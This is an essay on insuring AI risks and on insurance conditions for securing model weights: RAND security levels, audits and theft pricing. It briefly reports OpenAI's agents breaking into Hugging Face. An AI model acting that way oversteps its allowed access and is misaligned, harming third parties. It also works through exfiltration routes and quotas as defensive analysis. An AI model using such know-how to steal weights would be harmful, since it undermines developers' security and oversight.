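The broker Gallagher Re, which has a commercial interest in how insurers assess AI, argued in June 2026 that current evaluations of AI models are unfit for underwriting. Trout and colleagues are more hopeful. They would use performance test scores in place of the claims records that AI insurers lack, and combine those scores with data on how much each customer uses AI.

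The two positions are largely compatible, because a test can help an insurer compare customers even if it is nearly useless for setting a price. Trout and colleagues cite researchers who tried to extract copyrighted books from leading models of similar ability and age. The results varied greatly between developers, apparently because their safeguards differed. An insurer can use a test like that to judge which of two applicants is the better risk.

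The price also depends on how often failures happen in ordinary use and what each one costs. Suppose testers try 5,000 times to get the banking agent to approve an improper transfer, and none of the attempts succeeds. Statistically, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.06%, which would mean 1,200 failures a year if the agent handles two million similar conversations. Most might cost a few hundred dollars each, but if one in a thousand led to a $5 million lawsuit, lawsuits would cost the insurer about $6 million a year. The true rate could also be zero, in which case the insurer would pay nothing. Ordinary customers are less devious than testers, so the real rate is probably well below 0.06%, but the test cannot show how far below.

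The cost of the worst failures matters more as agents take on more important work. By AIUC's count, AI incidents doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while usage grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. AIUC says the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. Over roughly the same period, the largest claims grew. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, and in 2025 a solar company sued Google, saying it had lost contracts worth tens of millions of dollars because of false statements in Google's AI search results. Most existing tests measure how often a model fails, the part of the risk that seems to be improving.

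Weight security is even harder to test, because nobody can attempt 5,000 thefts. A custodian might hire a skilled team to try to steal its weights twice a year. If both attempts fail, the chance that the next equally good team succeeds could still be as high as 78%, based on the statistics alone. The insurer would learn much more from the team's account of how far it got and which control stopped it than from the fact that both attempts failed.

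### The eight-part insurance stack

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* is mainly a proposal for eight pieces of shared infrastructure, which Trout and colleagues call a stack. They believe that with this stack, companies could buy explicit AI cover with total limits in the billions of dollars by 2030.

| Part | What insurers would do |
| --- | --- |
| Incident data | Pool reports of incidents, near misses and claims in a common format |
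| Accumulation research | Model disasters that would hit many policyholders at once |
| Standards | Support minimum requirements that an auditor can check |
| Contract design | Agree on definitions, triggers and exclusions, and end silent cover |
| Risk selection | Add audits and adversarial tests to questionnaires |
| Pricing | Use test results, safeguards and AI usage as well as past claims |
| Monitoring | Keep testing during the policy, and later take data from cloud and model providers |
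| Incident response and claims | Line up technical experts beforehand, and ask for a structured forensic report before settling a major claim |

The parts of the stack depend on one another, which makes it hard to start. For example, insurers cannot enforce an exclusion for failures at the company that supplied the model without logs that show whose failure it was, and they will get those logs only if a standard requires them. They also prefer to keep their data to themselves, and Trout and colleagues complain that insurers often do so even where exemptions from competition law would let them share it.

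Their most persuasive precedent for sharing comes from medicine. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, US anaesthetists and their insurers began working together to analyse confidential claims and turn the findings into safety practices. Insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who adopted them. Deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Better drugs and equipment probably account for part of the fall, but the share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage also dropped, from 56% to 32%, as we would expect if doctors were learning from the worst cases.

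Some parts of the stack would help protect weights more than others. A shared record of attempted thefts would be valuable even if it were short, particularly if it included near misses. Forensic reports would also be valuable. Basing premiums on AI usage would do little, since a thief needs only one copy of the weights however many customers the model has.

Monitoring is a more awkward problem. Trout and colleagues want insurers to learn about their customers from the cloud companies and model developers that supply them, as car insurers learn about drivers from a tracker in the car. Information from these suppliers is useful because they are not the ones being insured. But when a policy covers the theft of weights, the suppliers are the policyholders because they keep the weights, so the insurer would be relying on the policyholder's own reports.

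Most of the plan concerns the many companies that build on or use other companies' models. Insurers can pool these companies' risks. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to provide virtually no cover for the largest catastrophes, and they look to mutuals and governments instead.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed

On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a US company must publish before it first sells shares to the public. In it, the company warned that its current insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI-related incidents (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). It added that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident (reported in EconoTimes, *Anthropic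 IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026).

These warnings do not show that Anthropic looked for more cover and failed to find it. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, because shareholders may sue over one that was left out. EconoTimes' account of the dangers in the filing includes hostile use, replication and weapons, but not the theft of weights.

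The financial disclosures are firmer. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that insurance did not pay all of Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement and that cover for its directors and officers is becoming more expensive. Anthropic has also given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit. Every insurance policy has a limit, and cyber insurers such as Chubb generally exclude debts that exist only because of a contract, so Anthropic's own money probably backs much of what it has promised.

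OpenAI's cover is known only from press reports. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks with help from the broker Aon, though another person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. OpenAI had also considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims, and had discussed setting up a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures.

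Even the higher figure is small for a company of this kind. A $300 million policy would equal less than four days of Anthropic's revenue, which was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes. If Anthropic had a 2% chance each year of a claim that used up the whole policy, the cover would be worth about $6 million a year to it, plus something for the reduced uncertainty. An insurer that demanded a control costing much more than this, such as cutting research systems off from outside networks, would probably lose the customer. Conditions on a policy of this size could influence a small inference partner that cannot do business without insurance, but they would have little effect on the developers whose weights are most worth stealing.

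## Security conditions an insurer could set for weight custody

An insurer that covered the theft of weights would have to write its own security conditions, since AIUC-1 mostly concerns how an AI agent behaves. RAND's five security levels are the obvious place to start, but a policy could not just require "SL3". RAND illustrates each level with a long list of measures, but it accepts that a custodian might reach the same protection in other ways and warns readers not to treat the lists as a standard. Two competent reviewers could therefore disagree about whether a host had reached SL3, and after a $50 million theft the host and its insurer would have good reason to. The insurer needs narrower conditions that an auditor can check one at a time, and it should require all of them, because extra spending on one kind of defence doesn't make up for a gap in another.

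### Five controls as policy conditions

The table turns five of RAND's controls into insurance conditions. The headcount and screening interval come from RAND, while the other intervals and the effects on a claim are only one possible design.

| What the insurer asks for | Evidence | Recheck | Effect of a breach on a claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At most 20 people can copy the weights | An access list that the auditor exports itself and compares with the logs | Every three months | Higher retention if the thief used a surplus account |
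| Hardware limits how fast data can leave | The auditor measures the limit and tries to send out a dummy file | Every six months and after network changes | Lower limit if the weights left by an unrestricted route |
| Weights stay encrypted except inside the chips that run them | A signed report from each chip on its own software | At every restart | No cover for copies on machines that failed the check |
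| Staff with access pass a background screening | Dates and outcomes for a sample of staff, without the personal files | Every six months | No payment for a theft by someone the host had not screened |
| An outside team tries to steal the weights | The team's report and logs | Every year and after major changes | A failed test changes the terms, and hiding one cancels the cover |

**Access.** RAND suggests that at SL3, up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a system that restricts output, 50 may work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 may copy them. Some of its experts wanted the total in the low tens, and others thought such cuts unnecessary or impractical. For an insurer, the exact limit matters less than having one, because a headcount is easy to verify and hard to dispute after a theft. The count should include accounts that AI agents use.

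**Outgoing data.** RAND gives the example of a quota of one gigabyte a month for each researcher, with at most 50 accounts. A thief could reduce a one-terabyte model from 16 bits per weight to four and still have a fairly good model, leaving about 250 gigabytes to extract. One account would need almost 21 years to extract that much, but 50 accounts together would need five months. An insurer should therefore limit the total across all accounts. RAND suggests that such a system allow out less than 1% of the size of the weights per year, which 50 full quotas would exceed in the first month.

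At SL4, RAND suggests a hardware limit that caps the combined traffic on all connections at about 5% of the weights' size per year. For a two-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or roughly 800 tokens a second, which is enough for a research team but not for a popular chatbot. RAND's experts disagreed about this control more than about most others. Some called it incredibly useful, while others thought it both ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. An insurer could require the strict limit for backups and research systems, and require the public service to return only text.

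**Encryption in use.** Some chips can restrict decryption to a protected area that runs only approved code, a technique called confidential computing. They can also sign a statement of which software they are running, which an outsider can check without trusting the host. This is unusually good evidence for an insurer, but the protection has gaps. According to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the server's main processor, and commercial versions of confidential computing still don't cover physical attacks. The insurer would therefore still need somebody to inspect the building. An attacker might also combine several approved operations to leak the weights.

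**Screening.** The *SL5 Standard* aims to stop much stronger attackers than SL3 does, but it asks for new background checks only every 13 months for the most sensitive jobs. It adds intensive monitoring between checks, and warns that private employers may need government help to vet people adequately. RAND cites a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, other people had noticed worrying behaviour beforehand. An insurer might therefore learn more by asking how a host handles reports from staff about their colleagues than by paying for a second background check.

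At SL3, RAND calls for attack tests by an elite outside team with generous funding, the system's design and code, and an employee's login. At SL4, it also calls for software inside the protected system that keeps trying to send data out. An insurer could ask for those results every month at little cost.

Under most of the conditions in the table, a breach reduces the payment only if it helped the thief. This is milder than the Travelers case, where one disputed answer ended the policy. When a breach did help the thief, the insurer could still pay the developer and then recover the money from the host, if the host can pay.

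### A cloud host that fails the test

Suppose a cloud host that stores a leading model applies for the same policy as the inference partner in the earlier example, with a $50 million limit and a $1 million retention. The insurer hires an outside team to test the host's security. After nine days the team finds that the backup system accepts an administrator password from the office network. The team copies a dummy weights file to an office computer, but the limit on outgoing data stops them from sending it out.

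By RAND's reasoning, an SL3 custodian should have two independent layers of defence, each able to protect the weights if the other fails, and testers should treat the loss of either layer as a failure of the whole system. A host that loses one layer in a test therefore fails even if no weights are taken. This is sensible because a more skilled thief might know a way around the remaining layer.

The insurer offers cover with a $10 million retention until the host repairs the backup system. The higher retention alone would not change what the host pays after a large theft. If the loss is $76 million, as before, the insurer pays its $50 million limit and the host pays the remaining $26 million with either retention. To make the host pay more, the insurer also has to cut its limit by $9 million, to $41 million, which would raise the host's share to $35 million.

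Suppose the fault raises the yearly chance of a theft from 1% to 3%.

| Terms | Host's expected loss with the fault | After the repair | Yearly gain from repairing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original terms throughout | $780,000 | $260,000 | $520,000 |
| Stricter terms until the repair | $1,050,000 | $260,000 | $790,000 |

If a separate backup system costs $600,000 a year to run, only the stricter terms give the host a financial reason to build it. The insurer still expects to pay out $1.23 million a year while the fault remains, compared with $500,000 once it is fixed, so it would set a deadline of perhaps 90 days and then test again.

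The higher retention would not influence a host with only $20 million in assets, because it would lose everything in a theft on either set of terms. The insurer should refuse to cover that host until it makes the repair. The policy should also require any host to tell the weight owner about a failed test, since the owner may prefer to move its model elsewhere.

### When the weights are split between hosts

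If three hosts each hold one share of a model's weights and any two shares can restore them, the insurer has to check how the hosts are connected as well as how secure each one is. The *SL5 Standard* applies a similar idea to the links between an AI company's sites, requiring data to pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers so that a flaw in one company's product does not expose the data. The standard does not cover share custodians, but the same reasoning applies to them.

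| What two hosts might share | How it could defeat the split | What the auditor would compare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owner | One parent company can order both to hand over their shares | Parent companies, large shareholders and lenders |
| Country | One government can compel both | Where the shares are, and where the hosts and their parents are based |
| Staff | A thief can bribe one person who has access to both | Administrators and outside IT contractors |
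| Software | One unknown flaw opens both | Operating systems, login services and programs that manage keys |

In the earlier example, each host had a 2% chance a year of leaking its share, and the chance that at least two did so independently was about 0.12%. Now suppose that two of the hosts use the same key-management program, and that a thief has a 0.5% chance a year of exploiting an unknown flaw in it. The chance of losing the weights rises to about 0.6%, although an auditor who visited each host separately might find nothing wrong. Requiring three shares out of five would reduce this risk. The flaw would give the thief two shares, but the thief would still need a third from one of the other three hosts, and the chance of getting all three this way in a year is about 0.03%.

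Using different systems at different hosts adds some risk, because unfamiliar systems lead to mistakes. Comparing the hosts for shared weaknesses is also sensitive, since a list of every administrator and program at all of them would be very useful to a thief. A single auditor should make the comparison and tell the insurer only which hosts share a weakness. The auditor must also inspect the computer that splits and rejoins the weights, because it handles the complete file.

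### Who could judge a defence against a state

RAND's benchmark for an SL4 custodian includes a security team of about 100 people, at least ten of them with direct experience of state-level hacking groups. An insurer is unlikely to employ such a team for a few policies. It could hire specialists for each audit, much as insurers of nuclear plants send in engineers, but there are few of them and the laboratories want to hire them too.

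Better staff would not settle every question, because experts disagree. Some of those RAND interviewed thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. An insurer's conditions would therefore be most reliable up to SL3. The insurer could exclude thefts by states, but then it would have no financial reason to require security stronger than SL3.

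Cost is another limit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates very roughly that a basic audit of an AI company would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and a deeper one lasting several months $1 million or more. (Two of the paper's many contributors work for AIUC.) The basic audit relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor and cannot show whether staff follow the written rules. The deeper one can find basic failures in security controls, but it would use up at least two-thirds of the $1.5 million premium in the example. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to use audit reports that customers already have, which would help if those audits covered weight storage.

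### Whether laboratories would let an auditor in

OpenAI gave outsiders little access after its agents broke into Hugging Face. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the only external investigation was by three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. An insurer has more bargaining power than researchers over a company that needs a policy, because it can refuse to sell one.

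Goyal and colleagues also trained small neural networks to audit AI models, varying the networks' data, computing power and access to each model's inner workings. Data and computing power mattered most for measuring bias. Access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had passed off a model's answer to one question as its answer to another. The study did not cover security, but access is probably decisive there too, because reading more documents does not help an auditor if the custodian may have doctored them.

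*Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (Risk & Insurance, 2026) reports the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re's concern that insurers cannot assess models that few outsiders may use, such as Anthropic's Mythos. Restricted access matters less for assessing custody, because a laboratory could let an auditor examine its networks, logs and locks without letting anyone use the model.

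### What an audit report gives away

A full report on a custodian's security would list its weak points, and the insurer, its broker and several reinsurers might all want a copy. RAND would treat the details of an SL4 security system as sensitive information in their own right.

Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing "clean rooms" from company mergers, where a small team examines confidential documents in an isolated space. The full audit report could stay at the custodian's site, and the insurer could receive a short certificate listing which conditions the custodian met and what it must fix. The insurer would need the full report to settle a claim after a theft, so the auditor should keep a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that no longer matches if anyone edits the report. This arrangement would protect the custodian, but the insurer would learn less about which defences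 work and so would be slower to improve its conditions for other customers.

### Conditions that go out of date

Brundage and colleagues worry that audits could become box-ticking. They want a company's certificate to lapse or drop a grade when something important changes, though they acknowledge that nobody agrees yet on which changes should count. They suggest a thorough review once or twice a year for slower-moving matters such as general security.

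A reasonable approach is to settle claims using conditions that an auditor can count or measure, and to use open-ended attack tests to set the next year's terms. In such a test, a team with a $1 million budget might try to get a dummy file out. An insurer could replace the measurable conditions with a requirement to pass this test, but a custodian wants to know before a theft whether it has cover, and that should not depend on one attack team's luck. The list of conditions would still lag behind attackers, by up to a year if the insurer revised it at each renewal.

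### Who should choose the auditor

Several US proposals would have AI developers hire government-licensed private auditors. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require this of the largest developers, and Connecticut has enacted a pilot scheme with up to five such organisations. The law professor Gabriel Weil objects in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that developers would typically choose and pay the auditors, who would want their repeat business. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of securities could shop around for a favourable rating. Governments could withdraw the licences of lenient auditors, but Weil thinks a government with the expertise to do this well would have much less need for private auditors.

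Weil, who also contributed to Trout and colleagues' plan, would require developers to carry liability insurance instead. The insurer could hire the same specialists, but they would work for a company that loses money if they are wrong. The insurer could also lose money at any point in the year, so it has a reason to keep checking. His main example is Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing organisation that began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers.

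However, insurers also compete by asking fewer questions, as Schwarcz and Wolff found in cyber insurance. The problem could be worse for weights because thefts are rare. A host with a 2% chance of a theft each year has about a 90% chance of going five years without one, so an underwriter who approved it without a proper audit would probably look successful throughout. Reinsurance further weakens the incentive to audit properly. In the earlier example, the insurer bore only $10 million of a $50 million claim. AIUC arranges policies for which other insurers carry the risk, so Weil's argument applies more to those insurers than to AIUC.

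Weil accepts part of this. He writes that an insurer must bear the risk to verify well, but that this is not sufficient, because an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor when a catastrophe is too large for it to cover. He would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep some public oversight of the extreme risks.

Weil is probably right that an insurer would be a better client for an auditor than the developer, but the advantage is smaller for rare thefts than for fires or car crashes, where an insurer that misjudges its customers soon finds out. One remedy would be to let the reinsurers, who bear most of a large loss, choose the auditor. Allen proposes that governments license independent verifiers to make AI easier to insure, and reinsurers could choose from that list. They should also avoid an auditor that depends on one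 customer. In other industries, a common warning level is one customer providing 10% or 15% of an audit firm's yearly fees, but Brundage and colleagues note that staying below it could be hard with so few leading AI companies.

### When someone already requires the same controls

Some custodians already have to meet similar demands. RAND's SL3 list includes the security rules for US contractors that handle sensitive unclassified information, and its SL4 list includes the government's high-security standard for cloud services. A developer can also write controls into its contract with a host. The developer has more to lose than the insurer and knows its own model better.

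If a host already has a demanding government customer or a developer that monitors it closely, an insurer's conditions may add only paperwork. They could still help if nobody checks the existing promises, since a contract that limits access to 20 people has little effect unless someone checks how many accounts have access. A host that serves five developers might also prefer one shared audit to five separate ones. If the shared audit cost $1 million, split equally, each developer would pay $200,000.

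Insurance conditions could also fill gaps in the law. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". Goyal and colleagues note that the law did not require anyone to report the Hugging Face break-in, because it defines those incidents narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk. A theft of weights that had not yet hurt anyone would probably not count either. An insurer could require a custodian to report any suspected copying of weights, including failed attempts, within days.

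The conditions would add most at the leading developers, because a developer can audit its hosts but few outsiders can audit the developer. Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, expects the threat of losing cover to push AI companies towards clearer safety standards, as it pushed other companies towards multi-factor authentication. But the threat worked on companies that needed the insurance, and the largest developers may not need it.

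## Setting a premium with few recorded losses

After checking a custodian's security, an insurer still has to price the risk that remains. It multiplies the yearly chance of a theft by what it would have to pay, then adds its expenses and some profit. Car insurers can estimate that chance from millions of past crashes, but an insurer of model weights has only a handful of known leaks. The two best-known involved models that their developers had already given to outsiders.

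### The known leaks

Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023. According to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023), a user of the message board 4chan posted a torrent, which lets people download a file from one another, for the versions with 7 billion and 65 billion weights.

The Mistral model that leaked in January 2024 was a watermarked, compressed copy of an old model that the company had given to early customers, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. The old model was still valuable, since it matched or beat the best model Mistral had published openly in most early tests, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*.

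Anlatan, the company behind the AI service NovelAI, also lost control of a model. It said in a takedown notice, published by the code-sharing site GitHub, that one user had twice distributed its model and development code.

No later theft of a leading model's weights appears to have become public. Hugging Face has reported no theft of private weights in the July 2026 break-in. An insurer should not count the distillation that US agencies warned about in September 2026 among thefts of weights. It involved six China-based companies and the models Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

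The true number of thefts could be higher. People know about the LLaMA and Mistral leaks because somebody published the files, and a thief who wants to use a model has no reason to do that. Banerjee argues in a short blog post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, that a thief couldn't profit from selling public access either, since a state such as Russia lacks the chips and scale to match OpenAI's prices. Banerjee makes an exception for an unreleased model that is better value than anything on sale. Companies that discover a theft may also keep quiet. Schwarcz and Wolff say most organisations hid the cyber incidents they did not have to report, because they feared lawsuits, regulators and damage to their reputation.

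### Twenty custodian-years without a theft

Suppose an insurer finds no thefts at five well-guarded custodians over four years, or 20 custodian-years. If each custodian had a 13.9% chance of a theft each year, a record this clean would occur only 5% of the time, so 13.9% is the usual 95% upper bound. The record is also consistent with a chance of almost zero. If every theft used up a $500 million limit, the fair premium (the insurer's expected payment before expenses) could be anywhere from almost nothing to about $70 million a year per custodian.

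To set a single price, the insurer has to assume something about the yearly chance of theft before it looks at the record. Statisticians have two standard neutral assumptions. One treats every chance from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which works like adding one theft and two custodian-years to the record and gives 1/22, or 4.5%. The other, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, adds half a theft and one custodian-year and gives 0.5/21, or 2.4%. An insurer might instead use an expert's estimate of 1% and give it as much weight as 100 custodian-years of data.

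| Starting assumption | Chance after 20 clean years | Fair premium | Chance if the next 20 years include one theft | Fair premium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All chances equally likely | 4.5% | $23 million | 4.8% | $24 million |
| Jeffreys | 2.4% | $12 million | 3.7% | $18 million |
| Expert's 1% | 0.8% | $4 million | 1.4% | $7 million |

Insurers therefore set the price by judgement. The highest premium is more than five times the lowest, and it would still be more than three times the lowest after another 20 custodian-years of records that included a theft.

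The insurer also has to decide which companies' records to count. Adding ten companies that share their weights more freely would bring in the LLaMA and Mistral leaks, making two leaks in 60 custodian-years. The plausible annual chance of a leak would then run from 0.4% to 11.5%, and the fair premium from $2 million to $58 million. This range is a little narrower, but a well-guarded custodian's premium would partly reflect the risks of companies that share more freely.

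Past losses may also be a poor guide to future ones. Trout and colleagues argue that insurers' usual way into a new market, selling limited cover and expanding it as claims data improve, won't work for AI because the technology changes faster than the data arrive. Insurers of weights face a similar problem, since better models are more worth stealing and attackers now have better tools.

### When thefts go unnoticed

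If custodians discovered only half of all thefts, the upper bound on the yearly chance of theft would double to about 28%. The insurer's claims costs would not double, because nobody claims for an undiscovered theft. Thefts discovered late are more expensive for the insurer. If thefts took two years to surface, the insurer could learn almost nothing from the last two of each custodian's four years without a recorded theft. It would effectively have ten custodian-years of experience, which gives an upper bound of 26% and a fair premium of up to $130 million.

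A premium that covers only the thefts people notice understates the harm from theft. If the true chance of theft is 4% a year, half of thefts stay hidden, and the insurer pays $500 million for each theft people notice, it breaks even by charging $10 million a year. But thefts happen twice as often as that premium implies.

Pricing from past claims could penalise hosts that monitor carefully. Suppose two hosts each have a 2% chance of a theft each year, but one would notice 90% of thefts and the other 30%. The first would have a 1.8% chance of a claim each year and the second 0.6%, so the first would look three times as risky. An insurer should give credit for good monitoring even though it brings in more claims, because a host that spots a slow transfer early may be able to stop it.

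### Whether claims could show that a control works

If a control halved a 2% yearly chance of theft, an insurer would need about 2,300 custodian-years of claims data with the control, and as many without it, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 15 custodians in each group, collecting that data would take about 150 years, or about 300 if custodians noticed only half the thefts. Marsh McLennan's comparisons of cyber controls drew on far more companies and far more frequent incidents.

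However, an insurer can give a custodian a reason to improve without pricing the risk accurately. In the earlier example, a host would buy a $4 million control if the discount on its $500 million policy was more than $1 million. An insurer that believed the control would halve the risk would offer a discount of about $11 million, $6 million or $2 million under the three assumptions in the table, and any of these would be enough. But the insurer would need evidence other than claims to conclude that the control halves the risk.

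### Building a price from the steps of a theft

Insurers that lack claims data can model how a loss would happen. Trout notes that this usually costs more than ordinary pricing and that insurers mostly do it where a single loss could be severe, as with earthquakes, terrorism and pandemics.

RAND's list of attacks, which falls into nine categories according to Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain*, is a good starting point for pricing the risk to model weights. An insurer could estimate the chance that an attacker completes each step of each attack route. The table does this for three routes with invented figures.

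| Route | Serious attempt in a year | Thief reaches the weights | Thief gets them out | Chance of theft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stolen login | 40% | 10% | 20% | 0.8% |
| Software flaw | 30% | 10% | 20% | 0.6% |
| Dishonest employee | 4% | 50% | 30% | 0.6% |

The total is about 2% a year, which makes the fair premium $10 million. If every estimated step were half its true value, the true total would be about 15% and the fair premium $76 million; if every step were double its true value, they would be 0.25% and about $1 million. Multiplying guesses also multiplies their errors, so the price is about as uncertain with this model as it was with the 20 clean years.

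The model is much better at comparing controls than at estimating the total risk. A cap on outgoing data that halved the chance of getting the weights out would roughly halve the total risk, whatever its true level. The model also shows where the cap would fail. An employee could carry the weights out on a drive. If the cap did nothing against employees, the total risk would fall only to 1.3%, and the insurer would know to ask about searches at the door.

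Attack tests can improve the two middle columns of the table, but they can't show how many thieves will try to steal the weights. An insurer depends on experts for that, and some of them work for governments and can't share what they know.

The premium also depends on how the insurer combines experts' estimates. If three experts put the yearly chance of a theft at 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the middle estimate gives a premium of $5 million and the average gives $18.5 million. An insurer that thinks each expert is equally likely to be right should use the average, since it must pay the claims if the most pessimistic expert is right.

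### Writing the disaster first

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a routine for pricing AI disasters that have never happened. It sorts events into those people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those nobody has thought of. If an insurer bases premiums on past claims, it prices only the observed events. A related mistake, which the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, is to assume that nothing worse than the worst past event can happen.

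US terrorism insurers already estimate losses from hypothetical attacks. A 2024 questionnaire for the federal Terrorism Risk Insurance Program asked them to estimate their losses from a car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta. It specified the explosive, the amount of radioactive caesium, the wind and the districts affected.

Carpenter and his co-authors propose that an agency, which could be an insurer, a non-profit or a government body, write a detailed scenario. Underwriters who did not write it then estimate its probability and the loss it would cause. The agency combines their estimates with what people have learned from real events and publishes the result. It then repeats the process with a new scenario, each time describing something previously unimagined.

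The simplest mathematics behind this comes from insurance. Total losses up to time t are

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of disasters so far and each Z is the cost of one of them. In a compound Poisson process, disasters arrive at random at a steady average rate, and their costs are independent of one another and of how many there are. The expected loss per year is then the yearly rate multiplied by the average cost. The table applies this to three invented stories about one custodian.

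| Story | Yearly chance | Harm | Expected harm per year | Expected payment with a $500 million limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An employee sells the weights to a rival | 0.5% | $100 million | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Criminals publish the weights | 1% | $300 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| A state uses the weights in a major cyberattack | 0.2% | $2 billion | $4 million | $1 million |

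The rate is 1.7% a year and the average cost is about $441 million, so the expected harm is $7.5 million a year. The insurer would expect to pay only $4.5 million a year. The state's cyberattack accounts for more than half of the expected harm but less than a quarter of the insurer's expected payout, so a premium based on that payout would give the custodian too little reason to guard against states.

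Carpenter and colleagues want different people to write the stories and to price them. This seems wise, because people who invent a disaster may overestimate how likely it is. They also want each story to include an earlier decision that would have prevented the loss, which an insurer could then make a condition of the policy. For example, if an administrator in the story copied the weights over eleven nights and a cap on outgoing data would have stopped him, the insurer could require that cap.

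The case for the routine is mainly theoretical. It assumes that people record imagined events in full and never forget them, which institutions often fail to do. Each added detail also makes a story less likely to come true exactly as written, yet readers often find a detailed story more convincing. Underwriters would have to price a range of similar thefts, not just the one described.

### What insurers charge for not knowing

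Trout gives the usual premiums for two kinds of insurance as a share of the coverage limit. Insurers he spoke to suggested much higher prices for covering catastrophic AI liability.

| Cover | Premium as a share of the limit | Premium on a $500 million limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber | 0.05% to 0.5% | $0.25 million to $2.5 million |
| Technology errors and omissions | 0.3% to 3% | $1.5 million to $15 million |
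| Catastrophic AI liability | About 6% to 10% | $30 million to $50 million |

Insurance for very large and complex cyber risks occasionally costs about ten times the usual cyber rate. The AI prices were for limits of up to a few hundred million dollars, and Trout expects insurers would mostly refuse to sell much more than $500 million of such cover. The inference partner in the first example paid $1.5 million for a $50 million limit, or 3% of the limit, which is at the top of the technology range.

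Insurers usually aim to pay out about half of their premiums in claims. At that ratio, an AI premium of 6% to 10% of the limit would imply they expected to pay 3% to 5% of the limit each year. The two neutral assumptions gave similar figures, 2.4% and 4.5%, but this is probably a coincidence, since the insurers were pricing harm done by AI systems rather than the theft of weights.

Part of a high premium can be a charge for ambiguity, where the insurer doesn't know the odds of a loss, rather than for odds it knows are bad. Trout, citing Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993), says that premiums for new risks tend to start high for this reason and because it is unclear what the policies cover. Clearer definitions of theft could therefore lower premiums even if custodians' security stayed the same.

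An insurer can rationally charge more when it is unsure how likely a loss is. Suppose it covers 20 custodians and knows that each has a 3% chance of a theft in a year. The chance of three or more thefts that year is about 2.1%. Now suppose it knows only that the chance is either 1% for all of them or 5% for all of them, with equal probability. The average is still 3%, but the chance of three or more thefts rises to about 3.8%. If the insurer is wrong about one custodian, it is wrong about them all, so its mistakes do not cancel out. It therefore needs more capital, even without counting the risk of a single attack that hits several custodians.

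If the insurer adds the same charge to every policy, it doesn't reward custodians for being careful. It could instead reduce the charge for custodians that let it see more. A custodian might pay $25 million while the insurer is unsure how safe it is and $15 million once an audit shows that it is among the safer ones, so even a $1 million audit would be well worth buying.

Competition, however, pushes premiums down. Trout expects some insurers to underprice ordinary AI cover to win customers and collect data. Insurers could also underprice cover for weights without meaning to. If three insurers each made one of the three starting assumptions above, they would quote $23 million, $12 million and $4 million, and the custodian would choose the most optimistic insurer, which would also have the least money to spend on audits.

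### How insurers priced pandemics, terrorism and cyberattacks

Trout looked at how insurers had priced earlier catastrophic risks and concluded that they do fairly well with risks they know to be uncertain and badly with risks nobody had imagined.

Life insurers include pandemics in their models, and they came through Covid-19 fairly well. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income took heavy losses because they had not foreseen long lockdowns. Many of them thought their policies excluded pandemics, but courts ruled against them.

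Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, US insurers usually included terrorism in standard commercial policies at no extra cost. Earlier attacks that cost hundreds of millions of dollars did little to change this. After the 2001 attacks cost them $32.5 billion, insurers excluded terrorism or charged far more for it. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the premium for each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. Companies have since built models of terrorism risk. Underwriters told researchers that the models are very uncertain but better than nothing.

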